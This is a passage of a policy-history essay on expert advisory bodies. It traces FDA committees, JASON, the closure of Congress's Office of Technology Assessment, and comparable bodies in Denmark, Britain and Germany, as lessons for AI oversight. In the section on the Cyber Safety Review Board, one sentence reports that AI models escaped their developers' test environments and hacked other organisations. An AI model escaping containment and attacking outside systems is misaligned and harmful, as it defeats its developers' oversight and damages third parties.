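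The FDA could have asked the committee to reconsider, but only eight votes in the whole period were repeats. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as a way to avoid scrutiny before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but Daval and colleagues counted meetings and didn't study motives. The FDA may also have wanted to avoid the time and expense of a second meeting.

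### Agreement and influence

An agency can agree with its advisers without being influenced by them. In the second study's final count, committees had supported 71% of the new drugs and the FDA had approved 78%. If they had made their decisions independently at those rates, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time:

0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22 ≈ 0.62

The actual figure, 88%, is much higher. But the committee and the FDA's own reviewers saw the same trial results, so they would often have reached the same conclusion independently. Daval and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may organise a meeting in a way that favours the decision it wants.

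Committees sometimes disagree with the agency, though. In July 2026 one committee voted 9–3 against a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after FDA staff reported that it had missed its main targets in a trial. The next day the same committee voted 10–3 for a melanoma drug that the agency had already rejected twice (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

Public advice can also influence people outside the agency. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study with Daval. The dispute helped publicize the weak evidence for the drug, which gave other decision-makers good reason to be careful. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials.

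### When the agency stops asking

The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Since 2007 the agency has had to either refer a new kind of drug to a committee before approving it or explain why it didn't. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

The decline continued under the Trump administration. The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings across all subjects in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who used a narrower count, found that the agency went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024 (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). This increase is much less clear than the fall in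 meetings, because seven votes are too few to establish a trend. An agency that went against 16% of votes on average would go against at least three of seven about 9% of the time by chance.

George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, said in September 2025 that he wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. He considered them redundant and a lot of work for both the company and the agency. The FDA had also begun publishing its drug rejection letters, which made its reasoning easier to see. But Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, said in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that the letters explain decisions the agency has already made, while a committee meets early enough to change them.

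In 2025 the FDA also tried "expert panels", which critics found one-sided. RAPS reported that Daval and Kesselheim argued the panels might break the law on advisory committees, because they let the agency avoid independent advisers whose recommendations it couldn't predict. The regular committees returned in 2026 after nine months without a meeting, but only in a limited way, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

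### JASON

JASON, a group of a few dozen academics with security clearances, has no fixed role in any decision but has influenced some important ones. Government agencies bring it questions and pay for the studies, and its members spend several weeks together each summer working on the answers. This gives them time for calculations they couldn't do in a one-day committee meeting.

JASON's best-known success came in 1995, when the Clinton administration was deciding whether a treaty against nuclear tests should still allow very small explosions. Some officials wanted to use them to check ageing warheads. JASON members worked with experienced weapons designers and concluded that small tests would add little to confidence in the existing warheads. Their study answered the main technical objection to a full ban when President Clinton needed to decide, and in August he announced that the United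 States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. JASON wasn't the only influence on him, because the directors of the weapons laboratories had also accepted the ban in return for a large research programme.

Influential advice can also be bad. In 1966 JASON scientists proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops and trucks moving from North to South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, adopted the idea, and the military built a very expensive version that did not stop the flow of supplies.

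JASON protects its independence by choosing its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted it to accept three people DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost DARPA's support, but another Pentagon office took over that role. But members tend to choose people like themselves, and for decades nearly all of JASON's members were male physicists.

In March 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which JASON worked, explaining that it now needed only one study instead of several. Other agencies commissioned studies through the same contract, so the decision threatened those too. Within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, provided a temporary contract that ran until January 2020, and JASON kept working afterwards. It survived because more than one agency wanted its advice. A panel that serves a single overseer,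 as the EU's mainly does, would have no other sponsor to keep it going.

### Two AI panels with little to show so far

AISI inherited its advisory board from the government taskforce that preceded it. The members announced in September 2023 included Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. A board like this can help a new institute recruit researchers and gain the trust of intelligence agencies. But the board advises in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed a test or stopped a bad decision.

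US President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News in November 2026. The White House has announced no findings, so the report can't yet count as evidence that panels work.

Neither the president nor government departments have to follow the council's advice. In 2016 President Obama's council reported that several forensic methods, including bite-mark analysis, lacked good evidence that they worked. The Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations, but defence lawyers could cite the report in court because it was public. A public report on AI risks could be useful in the same way even if the administration rejected it.

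### Does a fixed place in the decision help?

Panels probably have the most influence when the law gives them a fixed place in the decision and the agency has staff who can use their advice. The reactor committee's history supports the point about the law. The committee advised the government both before and after the 1957 law, which made its warnings much harder to suppress. The FDA's experience also supports it, because the agency could use its committees less when its leaders decided the committees were too much trouble.

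JASON is the main counterexample. In 1995 it had no right to a hearing, but the government had a difficult question and wanted an answer. This suggests that a right to a hearing matters most when an agency would rather not hear the advice. That right also gives a panel some protection when the leadership changes, although it can't make anyone take the advice seriously.

The second part is harder to test because the nuclear regulator, the FDA and the weapons laboratories all have large technical staffs, so they don't show how a panel performs when the agency has hardly any experts of its own. An FDA cancer committee's meeting on four drugs in May 2025 offers a hint. A hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases, and an insider told BioSpace that the result was "absolute chaos". Even a panel of outsiders needs people inside the agency to find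 the right experts, prepare the evidence and write useful questions.

The EU panel will be a better test, since it combines a fixed legal role with a small staff. If it sent an alert that a new model could hack into power stations, the AI Office would have two weeks to decide whether the evidence justified using its powers. Its safety unit would probably have other investigations under way, and if it couldn't judge the claim in time, it would have to trust the panel or close the alert. The Commission could make closing alerts harder by promising to publish its reasons each time, with trade secrets removed.

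## Why did Congress close the Office of Technology Assessment?

The EU's scientific panel has a fixed legal role but a small staff. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), by contrast, employed well over a hundred specialists, but no one had to wait for its advice before making a decision. OTA opened in 1974 and closed in September 1995, after Congress stopped its funding.

The reason Congress closed OTA matters to anyone who wants to build technical knowledge into government. If OTA's work was poor, better staff might have saved it, but if Congress closed it despite good work, an AI overseer could hire excellent people and still be closed.

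### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress was voting on moon rockets, a supersonic airliner and missile defences, and it got most of its technical advice from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on the same scientists who had proposed a programme and would spend its money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes several such complaints from both parties.

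Emilio Daddario, a Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, also wanted the office to warn Congress early about pollution and other side effects of new technology. But Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress's rivalry with the president did more to get the law passed. Under the original bill, the president would have appointed four members of OTA's board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would influence seven of the eleven votes. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118. Democrats voted 180–39 in favour, while Republicans split 76–79. President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

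Opponents of OTA had already raised some of the 1995 objections in 1972. H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office (GAO's name until 2004) could not hire a few people to do the job. Critics in industry feared that technology assessment would become "technology harassment".

### How OTA worked

The final law gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and Senate. The board appointed the director and had to approve each study. Committee chairs could request a study on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board and the director could also start studies, but ordinary members of Congress could not.

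A full assessment usually went like this:

1. A committee chair made a request, normally with the agreement of the senior member from the other party, and the board approved it.
2. OTA put together a small team from different fields.
3. The team recruited an outside advisory panel that included people who disagreed. For a study of drug prices, the panel had economists, activists and drug company officials.
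4. Staff and contractors reviewed the evidence and held workshops, and outside reviewers criticised the drafts.
5. The report set out several policies that Congress could adopt and the likely effects of each, without recommending one.

An OTA study took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars, according to *Science and Congress*, a history of the office published by The New Atlantis. OTA consulted as many as 2,000 outsiders a year. The law didn't let it run laboratories or test facilities, so it worked mainly at the first two of the four levels of competence described earlier. Its staff could read the evidence and question the people who produced it, but they couldn't repeat the experiments.

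OTA also had the power to demand documents, but apparently never used it. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that if an agency held back information, OTA could instead ask for help from several board members who chaired powerful committees.

In just over two decades OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop records as well as full assessments. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, though temporary staff and contractors brought the total to around 200. Sources usually give its final budget as $21.9 million, but the Congressional Research Service puts it at $21.3 million, after Congress took back $0.7 million during the year.

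### One report, from request to law

In 1983 the House Government Operations Committee, then chaired by Jack Brooks, asked OTA whether polygraphs, or lie detectors, work. The Reagan administration wanted to test more government employees to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA reviewed existing studies of real and simulated investigations, without doing experiments of its own, and published its findings that year.

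OTA found that polygraphs detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, but with a significant rate of error. It found no scientific support for using them to screen employees.

Screening is harder because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employees are leaking secrets, and that the test gives the right answer for 90% of the guilty and 90% of the innocent. Nine of the ten leakers fail, but so do 99 innocent people, so about 92% of those who fail are innocent. The same test would be much more useful in a criminal case with two suspects, one of them guilty.

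Five years after the report, in 1988, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. The New Atlantis credits OTA's findings with a large part in its passage, and the Supreme Court later cited the report. But Congress chose to exempt government agencies, even though their plans had prompted the request for the report.

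Few OTA reports can be matched neatly to a law. According to Blair, both sides in the debate on the Clean Air Act used OTA staff to work out how a proposed rule would affect a particular state. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers for the Social Security Administration. It judged the plan sound but found that officials had not thought enough about how they would use the computers. Congress drew on OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars.

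### Early trouble

OTA's early studies looked political because board members could place their own aides on its staff. In May 1977 Daddario, its first director, resigned suddenly amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, then chair of the board, wanted to replace him with a former aide. A Republican left the board a week later and complained that Kennedy had made OTA a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over OTA, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out.

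OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, insisted on choosing the staff himself. One senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, but Peterson won. He then asked more than 5,000 outsiders what OTA should study and drew up a list of priorities, but the committee chairs on the board wanted OTA to answer their own questions first. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, also objected to a proposed study of population growth that would discuss contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979.

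John Gibbons, a physicist who ran OTA for the next 14 years, surveyed the committees each year about what they needed. This made OTA more useful to them, but it meant giving up much of Daddario's early-warning system.

Complaints about quality and overlap came from Democrats too. Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, told its leaders in 1979 that colleagues called its studies mediocre and that most of the studies gathered dust in a warehouse. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of shoddy, duplicative work that matched Kennedy's opinions. By contrast, a 1977 GAO review quoted by the history website Bunk credited OTA with "significant contributions in areas of concern to Congress".

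### The missile-defence reports

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. In April 1984 OTA published a paper on it by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became defence secretary. Carter judged the system so unlikely to work as promised that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

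The Pentagon objected strongly to the paper, and the administration accused OTA of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the analysts were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused some staff of wanting to discredit the programme.

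The critics had a fair point about procedure, since Carter's paper was a background study and hadn't gone through OTA's usual advisory panel. OTA's second report, in 1985, was more balanced but still gave supporters little hope. The third, in 1988, concluded that the system might destroy only "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for cutting the programme, and Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

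Better procedures also couldn't settle whether a system that stops some missiles but can't protect the whole country was worth building, because that depends on strategy and cost as well as physics. Richard Sclove, a critic whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argued that every technology assessment involves such value judgements, starting with which questions to ask. He thought OTA could hide these judgements by presenting its work as objective.

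### The votes of 1995

In 1993 a few conservatives in Congress tried to end OTA's funding but failed. Gibbons left to become President Clinton's science adviser, which may have strengthened the belief among Republicans that OTA leaned towards the Democrats. Board members warned his successor, Roger Herdman, that money would be tight and that OTA had to work faster. Herdman reorganised OTA's programmes and cut the number of managers.

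In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress, including the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the Senate Republicans formally backed abolishing OTA. The new House leaders never filled their six seats on OTA's board, leaving half of it vacant in the year OTA most needed defenders.

The bill to fund Congress for 1996 reached the House in June with no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed giving it $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of the glass company Corning, proposed giving it $15 million and moving it into the Library of Congress.

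| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House: replace Fazio's plan with Houghton's? | Yes, 228–201 |
| 21 June | House: add Houghton's plan to the bill? | No, 213–214 |
| 22 June | House: the same question again | Yes, 220–204 |
| 20 July | Senate: set aside a similar rescue plan? | Yes, 54–45 |

The House voted again because Democrats protested that the chair had closed the second vote while two of their members were still trying to vote. The American Institute of Physics report *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes the uproar that followed. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, defended the procedure but agreed to cancel the result. In the new vote, 220 members supported Houghton's plan, including about 30 Republicans and nearly all the Democrats, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations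 Act, 1996* (1995).

Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, led the attempt to save OTA in the Senate. His co-sponsors included two Republicans, Ted Stevens and Orrin Hatch, who had clashed with Peterson 16 years earlier. After the attempt failed, negotiators from the House and Senate had to agree on a single bill. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) predicted that all but one of the Republican negotiators would oppose OTA. By the end of July, the negotiators had agreed to abolish it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

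OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Most of its staff stayed almost to the end, and Herdman expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. Committees received more than 30 of them after the office had shut. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists in law, but several attempts to fund it again have failed.

### Partisan hostility

The voting pattern suggests that partisanship played a part. Nearly 200 House Republicans voted against Houghton's plan. Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed it and later described OTA as a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats that gave bad advice. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans thought OTA too liberal but rarely said so publicly, so the speeches of 1995 probably understate how much this view mattered.

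But some Republicans with good reason to resent OTA tried to save it. Curt Weldon, one of the House's strongest supporters of missile defence, called the closure shortsighted. In 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Blair doesn't think the missile-defence reports were the main cause of the closure. He has an interest in defending his old colleagues, but the timing supports his view. Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper came out in 1984, and OTA kept its funding.

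Hostility therefore helps to explain why Republican leaders were willing to lose OTA. It doesn't explain why they acted in 1995.

### A symbolic cut

The new majority's promise to shrink Congress explains the timing better. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, called it "an important occasion in a symbolic sense", according to the Congressional Record (1995). Republicans wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget before asking the rest of the government to accept cuts.

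One of the main reasons for the closure, according to Blair, was that Republicans could tell voters they had abolished a whole agency. OTA cost about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The bill saved around $200 million, and the planned 15% cut to GAO accounted for far more of that than closing OTA did, but voters would hardly notice a smaller GAO.

The fate of Houghton's plan supports him. The plan would have cut OTA's budget by about a third and removed 50 of its 190 jobs. Congress set aside $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, according to a later entry in the Congressional Record (1995), so abolition saved only about $9 million more in the first year than Houghton's plan would have. If money had been the main concern, Congress would have found the compromise hard to refuse.

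As a gesture, closing the office brought Congress little good publicity. The political scientist Bruce Bimber found that the press tended to present the closure either as shortsighted or as the end of another congressional perk, such as free ice deliveries.

### Slow reports

Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports often arrived after Congress had decided. This was the critics' best argument about OTA's performance. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee that requested a two-year study in its first month might receive it after the next election, when the chair who requested it could be gone.

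In *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), Herdman admitted that reports sometimes came too late, but pointed out that OTA also issued interim reports and testified on studies still in progress. When OTA was busiest, its staff testified more than once a week. It could also work faster when the job was to assess existing research, as it did in the polygraph review. Many of its subjects, such as nuclear waste, stayed on the agenda for decades.

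The National Academies, the scientific bodies that Republicans suggested as a replacement, were often slower than OTA. Blair, who worked at the Academies for 20 years after leaving OTA, thinks they may have struggled more with deadlines. OTA's lateness gave members of Congress a reason not to fight for it, but it can't have been a reason to prefer the alternatives.

### Duplication

Packard's main public argument was that the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the National Academies could do OTA's work. There was some overlap. For example, GAO had examined the Social Security computers before OTA did.

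But the three bodies worked differently from OTA. The Research Service answers questions from every member of Congress, usually within days. One of its employees told The New Atlantis that a project taking two weeks used to count as major. GAO mostly looked back at how agencies had spent their money. The National Academies usually ask a committee of scientists to agree on a recommendation, while OTA included people who disagreed and left the choice to Congress.

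The strongest evidence against Packard's argument comes from the Senate committee that also wanted to abolish OTA. Its report on the bill described OTA and the Research Service as "quite different" in purpose and method, and warned that merging them would substantially harm the Research Service. Congress also didn't pay anyone to take over OTA's work. The House bill cut GAO's budget and gave the Research Service no increase. If members had believed that the work was necessary and that other agencies could do it, they would presumably have given those agencies some of OTA's money.

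### Few members had a stake in it

OTA's design led it to work for committee chairs. The sponsors of the 1972 law stopped individual members from requesting studies because they wanted OTA to work on large questions. Houghton (1995, in *In Memoriam*) counted only 31 members of Congress who had ever served on its board. Most of the others had never asked OTA for anything, and Blair recalls that their offices were less likely than committee staff to read its reports.

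This mattered little while the same chairs stayed in power. In 1995 every House committee got a Republican chair, and OTA's most experienced users lost control of the budget. The 73 House Republicans first elected in 1994 had hardly had time to learn what OTA did. Only three of them (about 4%) voted for Houghton's plan on 22 June, compared with about 18% of the other House Republicans. The new members were also more committed to cutting government, so unfamiliarity can't account for the whole difference. But the difference is what one would expect if members who had worked with OTA were more likely to defend it.

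### Did neutrality make OTA weak?

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) connects how experts behave to the institution they serve. A president's advisers have one boss and good reason to support the president's policies. OTA had bosses in both parties and both chambers, and any of them might one day control its budget. On this view, OTA had a strong incentive to stay neutral in order to survive, in addition to holding neutrality as a professional ideal.

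The strategy worked for years, but Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies and no group that would fight for it. Gibbons described the problem this way: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The article also quotes Bimber's observation that OTA had a less formal part in making policy than the other congressional agencies did.

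Cato Unbound suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party. That seems doubtful. The Democrats, its most likely supporters, had just lost both chambers, and OTA had come close to disaster in 1977 because people thought it belonged to one Democratic senator.

OTA could have stayed neutral and still served more members of Congress. The Research Service also avoids taking sides, but it helps every member, so a new representative has a reason to value it from the first week. OTA could have offered short answers, based on its existing reports, to any office that asked. Blair would want a new OTA to do something similar by making its information easier for ordinary members to use. Answering these requests would have taken staff time away from the long studies, but those studies did little to protect OTA because few members read them.

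### Competence or political support?

OTA's opponents in 1995 mostly didn't point to serious mistakes in its work, as they should have been able to do if it had failed because it lacked competence. Packard told the House that OTA had "done a good job" and employed "good, solid professionals". He may have praised OTA to make the cut easier to accept, but other evidence supports his assessment. Gibbons' three reviewers stood by the most controversial paper, and surveys found that most congressional staff considered OTA's reports useful.

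Some of OTA's reports were late or forgettable, and it should have put its first missile-defence paper through the usual panel before publishing on such a divisive subject. But these faults were no worse in 1995 than in the 1980s, when Congress kept funding the agency, and by most accounts its work had improved since the 1970s.

The evidence therefore suggests that Congress closed OTA mainly because it had lost political support. The Republicans needed a visible cut, some of their leaders distrusted OTA, and too few members had used it enough to object. The outcome wasn't inevitable, though. If five of the 54 senators who voted against keeping OTA on 20 July had changed sides, both chambers would have gone into the final negotiations in favour of keeping it.

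## Why did some other technical bodies close and others survive?

OTA lost its funding even though many of its opponents respected its work. Three other technical bodies closed or lost their state support in different circumstances: President Nixon's science advisers in 1973, the Danish Board of Technology in 2011 and the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. The British and German parliaments have kept small technology offices for more than 35 years. Comparing these cases can suggest which explanations for OTA's closure apply more widely, but it can't prove any of them. There are only a few cases, and the closures are well known because they caused an argument, while bodies that faded away quietly are much harder to find.

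### Nixon's science advisers

The President's Science Advisory Committee was made up of eminent outside scientists, and President Eisenhower relied on it heavily after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Its members supervised panels of several hundred scientists, with help from a small White House office. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the advisers gave the president a check on government agencies, whose recommendations were sometimes self-serving.

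The usual explanation for the committee's end is that its members opposed Nixon in public. In 1969 he asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles. Former members and past science advisers testified against it, and one senator said he couldn't find any former presidential science adviser who favoured deploying it. Richard Garwin, a serving member, led a confidential review of a planned supersonic airliner and then testified against the plane in Congress. The scientists spoke as private citizens, but the White House could reasonably wonder whether it could still consult them in confidence.

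Guy Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation at the time and took over much of the White House office's work, calls it "simplistic" to blame the missile dispute alone (*In War and Peace*, 2002). In his account, the advisers had been losing influence for a decade. President Kennedy enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, which took over the defence questions on which the scientists had built their reputation. The advisers moved on to food, energy and the environment, where the answers depended more on economics and politics. President Johnson's circle then began to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War. In the autumn of 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with President Nixon, and learned that he was disbanding it.

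The White House gave a more flattering reason in January 1973. William Baker, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, said at a press conference that the science office had been so successful that the agencies now had enough skill to coordinate their own research, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*. This is hard to accept as the whole reason. An agency with more scientists can make a more persuasive case for its own projects, so the president would need independent advice at least as much as before.

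Congress had 60 days to object to the reorganisation and let it pass with little comment. One congressman told Stever that the president could organise his White House any way he wanted. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law. A comparable presidential committee, the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, followed in 1990.

### The Danish Board of Technology

The Danish Board of Technology advised parliament and also tried to involve the public in decisions about technology. It was known for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and then wrote recommendations. Parliament set up the first board in 1986 for a limited period and replaced it in 1995 with an independent public institution.

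On 15 November 2011, six weeks after a new centre-left government took office, the government and five other parties agreed to end the board's grant. The five ranged from the far-left Red-Green Alliance to the Conservatives, as the research minister, Morten Østergaard, told parliament when he introduced the bill (Østergaard, 2012, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). The board, called Teknologirådet in Danish, told its representatives the next day that the parties were looking for 300 million kroner for research. In a defence published by the Danish parliament, the board said its closure would save 10.4 million kroner, about 3% of that amount.

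Østergaard later calculated that closing the board completely would cost about 1 million kroner more than turning it into a private foundation. The government chose the foundation and gave it start-up money, but Østergaard refused it a regular grant because the closure was meant to free money for research. The foundation took over in June 2012 and has had to find its own customers, such as local authorities and the European Commission.

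Parties on the left and the right agreed to close the Danish board, so partisan hostility can't explain its closure. The board's entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of European parliaments' technology offices, points instead to a change in Danish politics. Members of parliament generally valued the board's work, but they had less use for independent assessments because politics had split into two rival blocs that talked to each other less. Their requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply in five years. The board has reason to blame politics rather than its own work, but the fall in requests would help to explain why no party insisted on saving it.

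The board had many admirers abroad, but they had no vote on its future. In a protest letter (EPTA, 2011), the heads of the British and German offices pointed out that the board was leading a €5.4 million European project to help other countries set up similar offices. The board had also been raising outside money since 2001 to expand its work, which may have made it easier for politicians to believe that it could manage without their support.

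### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents and recommended ways to prevent them. Its members came from government and technology companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. In a 2024 report, it blamed Microsoft's poor security culture for a Chinese group's theft of US officials' emails.

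DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) warned that the board existed only by executive order. The Department of Homeland Security had already asked Congress to put the board into law, but it had not done so by 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. That day the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

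The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine American telecoms companies. According to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the dismissals had significantly affected the investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start from scratch, because in her experience only people who had attended the interviews understood the notes well enough to write a report (Axios, 2025, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). Another member said it had taken the board a few years to work out how to run an investigation.

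The dismissals covered every advisory committee in the department, so there is little reason to think the administration was punishing this board for a particular finding. The board also had weaknesses. GovExec (2025) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a dismissed member who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, called it unsustainable in its existing form. Some telecoms companies had refused to share details of the Salt Typhoon attack because the board was part of the government's cybersecurity agency. Alperovitch wanted a new board with the power to compel evidence.

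Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks in September 2026, after AI models had escaped from their developers' test environments and hacked other organisations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members with five-year terms, the power to summon witnesses, and its own engineers and malware analysts. It would not assign legal blame, which might encourage companies to cooperate. In November a bipartisan group also proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Creating such a board by law would make it harder to abolish, but Trump's dismissal of the privacy board's Democrats shows that a president can still dismiss its members.

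### The British and German offices

OTA was an influential model for European parliaments, according to the review *Environmental Applications of GM Microorganisms*. Britain and Germany copied the idea on a much smaller scale.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations, because the government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. POST has only about a dozen permanent staff, plus doctoral students who usually come for three months, supported by research funders. Its board includes MPs and peers from several parties, outside scientists and parliamentary officials.

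POST is best known for its POSTnotes, briefings of a few pages that outside experts review before publication. They describe the evidence and the disagreements without recommending a policy. In December 2023, for instance, POST published a general explainer on AI. Every MP and peer can use the notes and ask the staff for advice, so a newly elected backbencher gets as much from POST as a committee chair does. A short note can help an MP to question a minister, but it lacks the depth to replace a study that takes a team 18 months.

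Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, known as TAB, has done longer studies since 1990. The Bundestag pays the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a large public research university, to run the office under contracts that normally last five years, so TAB's dozen or so researchers aren't Bundestag employees. Parliamentary groups and committees propose subjects, and a panel with one member from each parliamentary group chooses among them, normally by consensus. This means both government and opposition have usually agreed to a study before it starts.

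TAB's main reports often exceed a hundred pages, and the Bundestag's research committee has to accept them before publication. That gives politicians some control over timing but also requires them to deal with the report. TAB can work faster when it needs to, as it did with a study of ChatGPT published in April 2023, five months after the chatbot's release.

German politicians seem to regard technology assessment as part of their own job. The Bundestag research committee's name includes technology assessment, and in 2011 its chair wrote to the Danish parliament's president to protest against the planned closure of the Danish Board of Technology (Deutscher Bundestag, 2011, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*). OTA's board also consisted of politicians, but the House Republican leaders left their seats empty at a critical time.

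### Do the reasons for OTA's closure hold elsewhere?

| Body | Sponsor | Source of funds | Independence | Main audience | Likely cause of closure or survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | US Congress | Congress | Board split equally between the parties | Committee chairs | New majority wanted a visible cut, and few members used OTA |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | US president | White House | Outside scientists whom the president could dismiss | President | Lost influence, then the president's trust |
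| Danish Board of Technology | Danish parliament | State grant and outside contracts | Independent by law | Parliament and public | Parties wanted the money for research, and demand had fallen |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Department of Homeland Security | The department | Officials and company experts, with no law behind them | Government and industry | New administration dismissed all the department's advisers |
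| POST | Both Houses of Parliament | Both Houses | Cross-party board with outside scientists | All MPs and peers | Cheap, and useful to every member |
| TAB | Bundestag | Bundestag | Run by a research institute; politicians choose the subjects | Bundestag committees | Government and opposition both choose its work |

All four closures came within a year of a national election. Elections bring in politicians who have never used the body's work and want to show that they are changing something. But POST and TAB have survived many elections, including several changes of government, so an election gives politicians an opportunity to close a body but little reason to do so.

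Cost doesn't explain much either. OTA and the Danish board both cost little compared with the savings politicians wanted. POST's low cost may protect it, because closing it would save too little to make a good headline, but low cost didn't protect the Danish board.

A law protects a body from a president or minister who can't change it alone, but not from the legislature that wrote it. The science committee and the cyber board had no law behind them, so the executive could end their work in a day. The US reactor safeguards committee had one, which protected it in 2025. The Danish board also had one, but parliament repealed it. OTA's law is still in force but has no effect without funding. POST and TAB have survived on decisions of their parliaments and a contract.

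The best explanation is that a body survives when the people who control its money use its work and come from more than one party. OTA served mainly committee chairs, Nixon had stopped listening to his scientists, and Danish MPs were asking for fewer hearings. The cyber board fits less well, because the new administration dismissed its members before finding out whether it needed them.

The Flemish parliament's technology institute is an exception even to this explanation. Its director also signed the letter in defence of the Danish board, and the parliament closed the institute in 2012. Comparing a different set of survivors and closures might therefore lead to a different conclusion. POST and TAB may also have lasted because they rarely obstruct anything a government badly wants. Nixon's scientists would probably have lasted longer if they had kept quiet about missile defence, but they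 would have been less useful to Congress.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress asked the National Academies for more studies after 1995, but its use of the Academies soon fell back to the earlier level, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried for ten years to revive OTA. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, then introduced a bill to do so in every Congress from 2015 to 2024.

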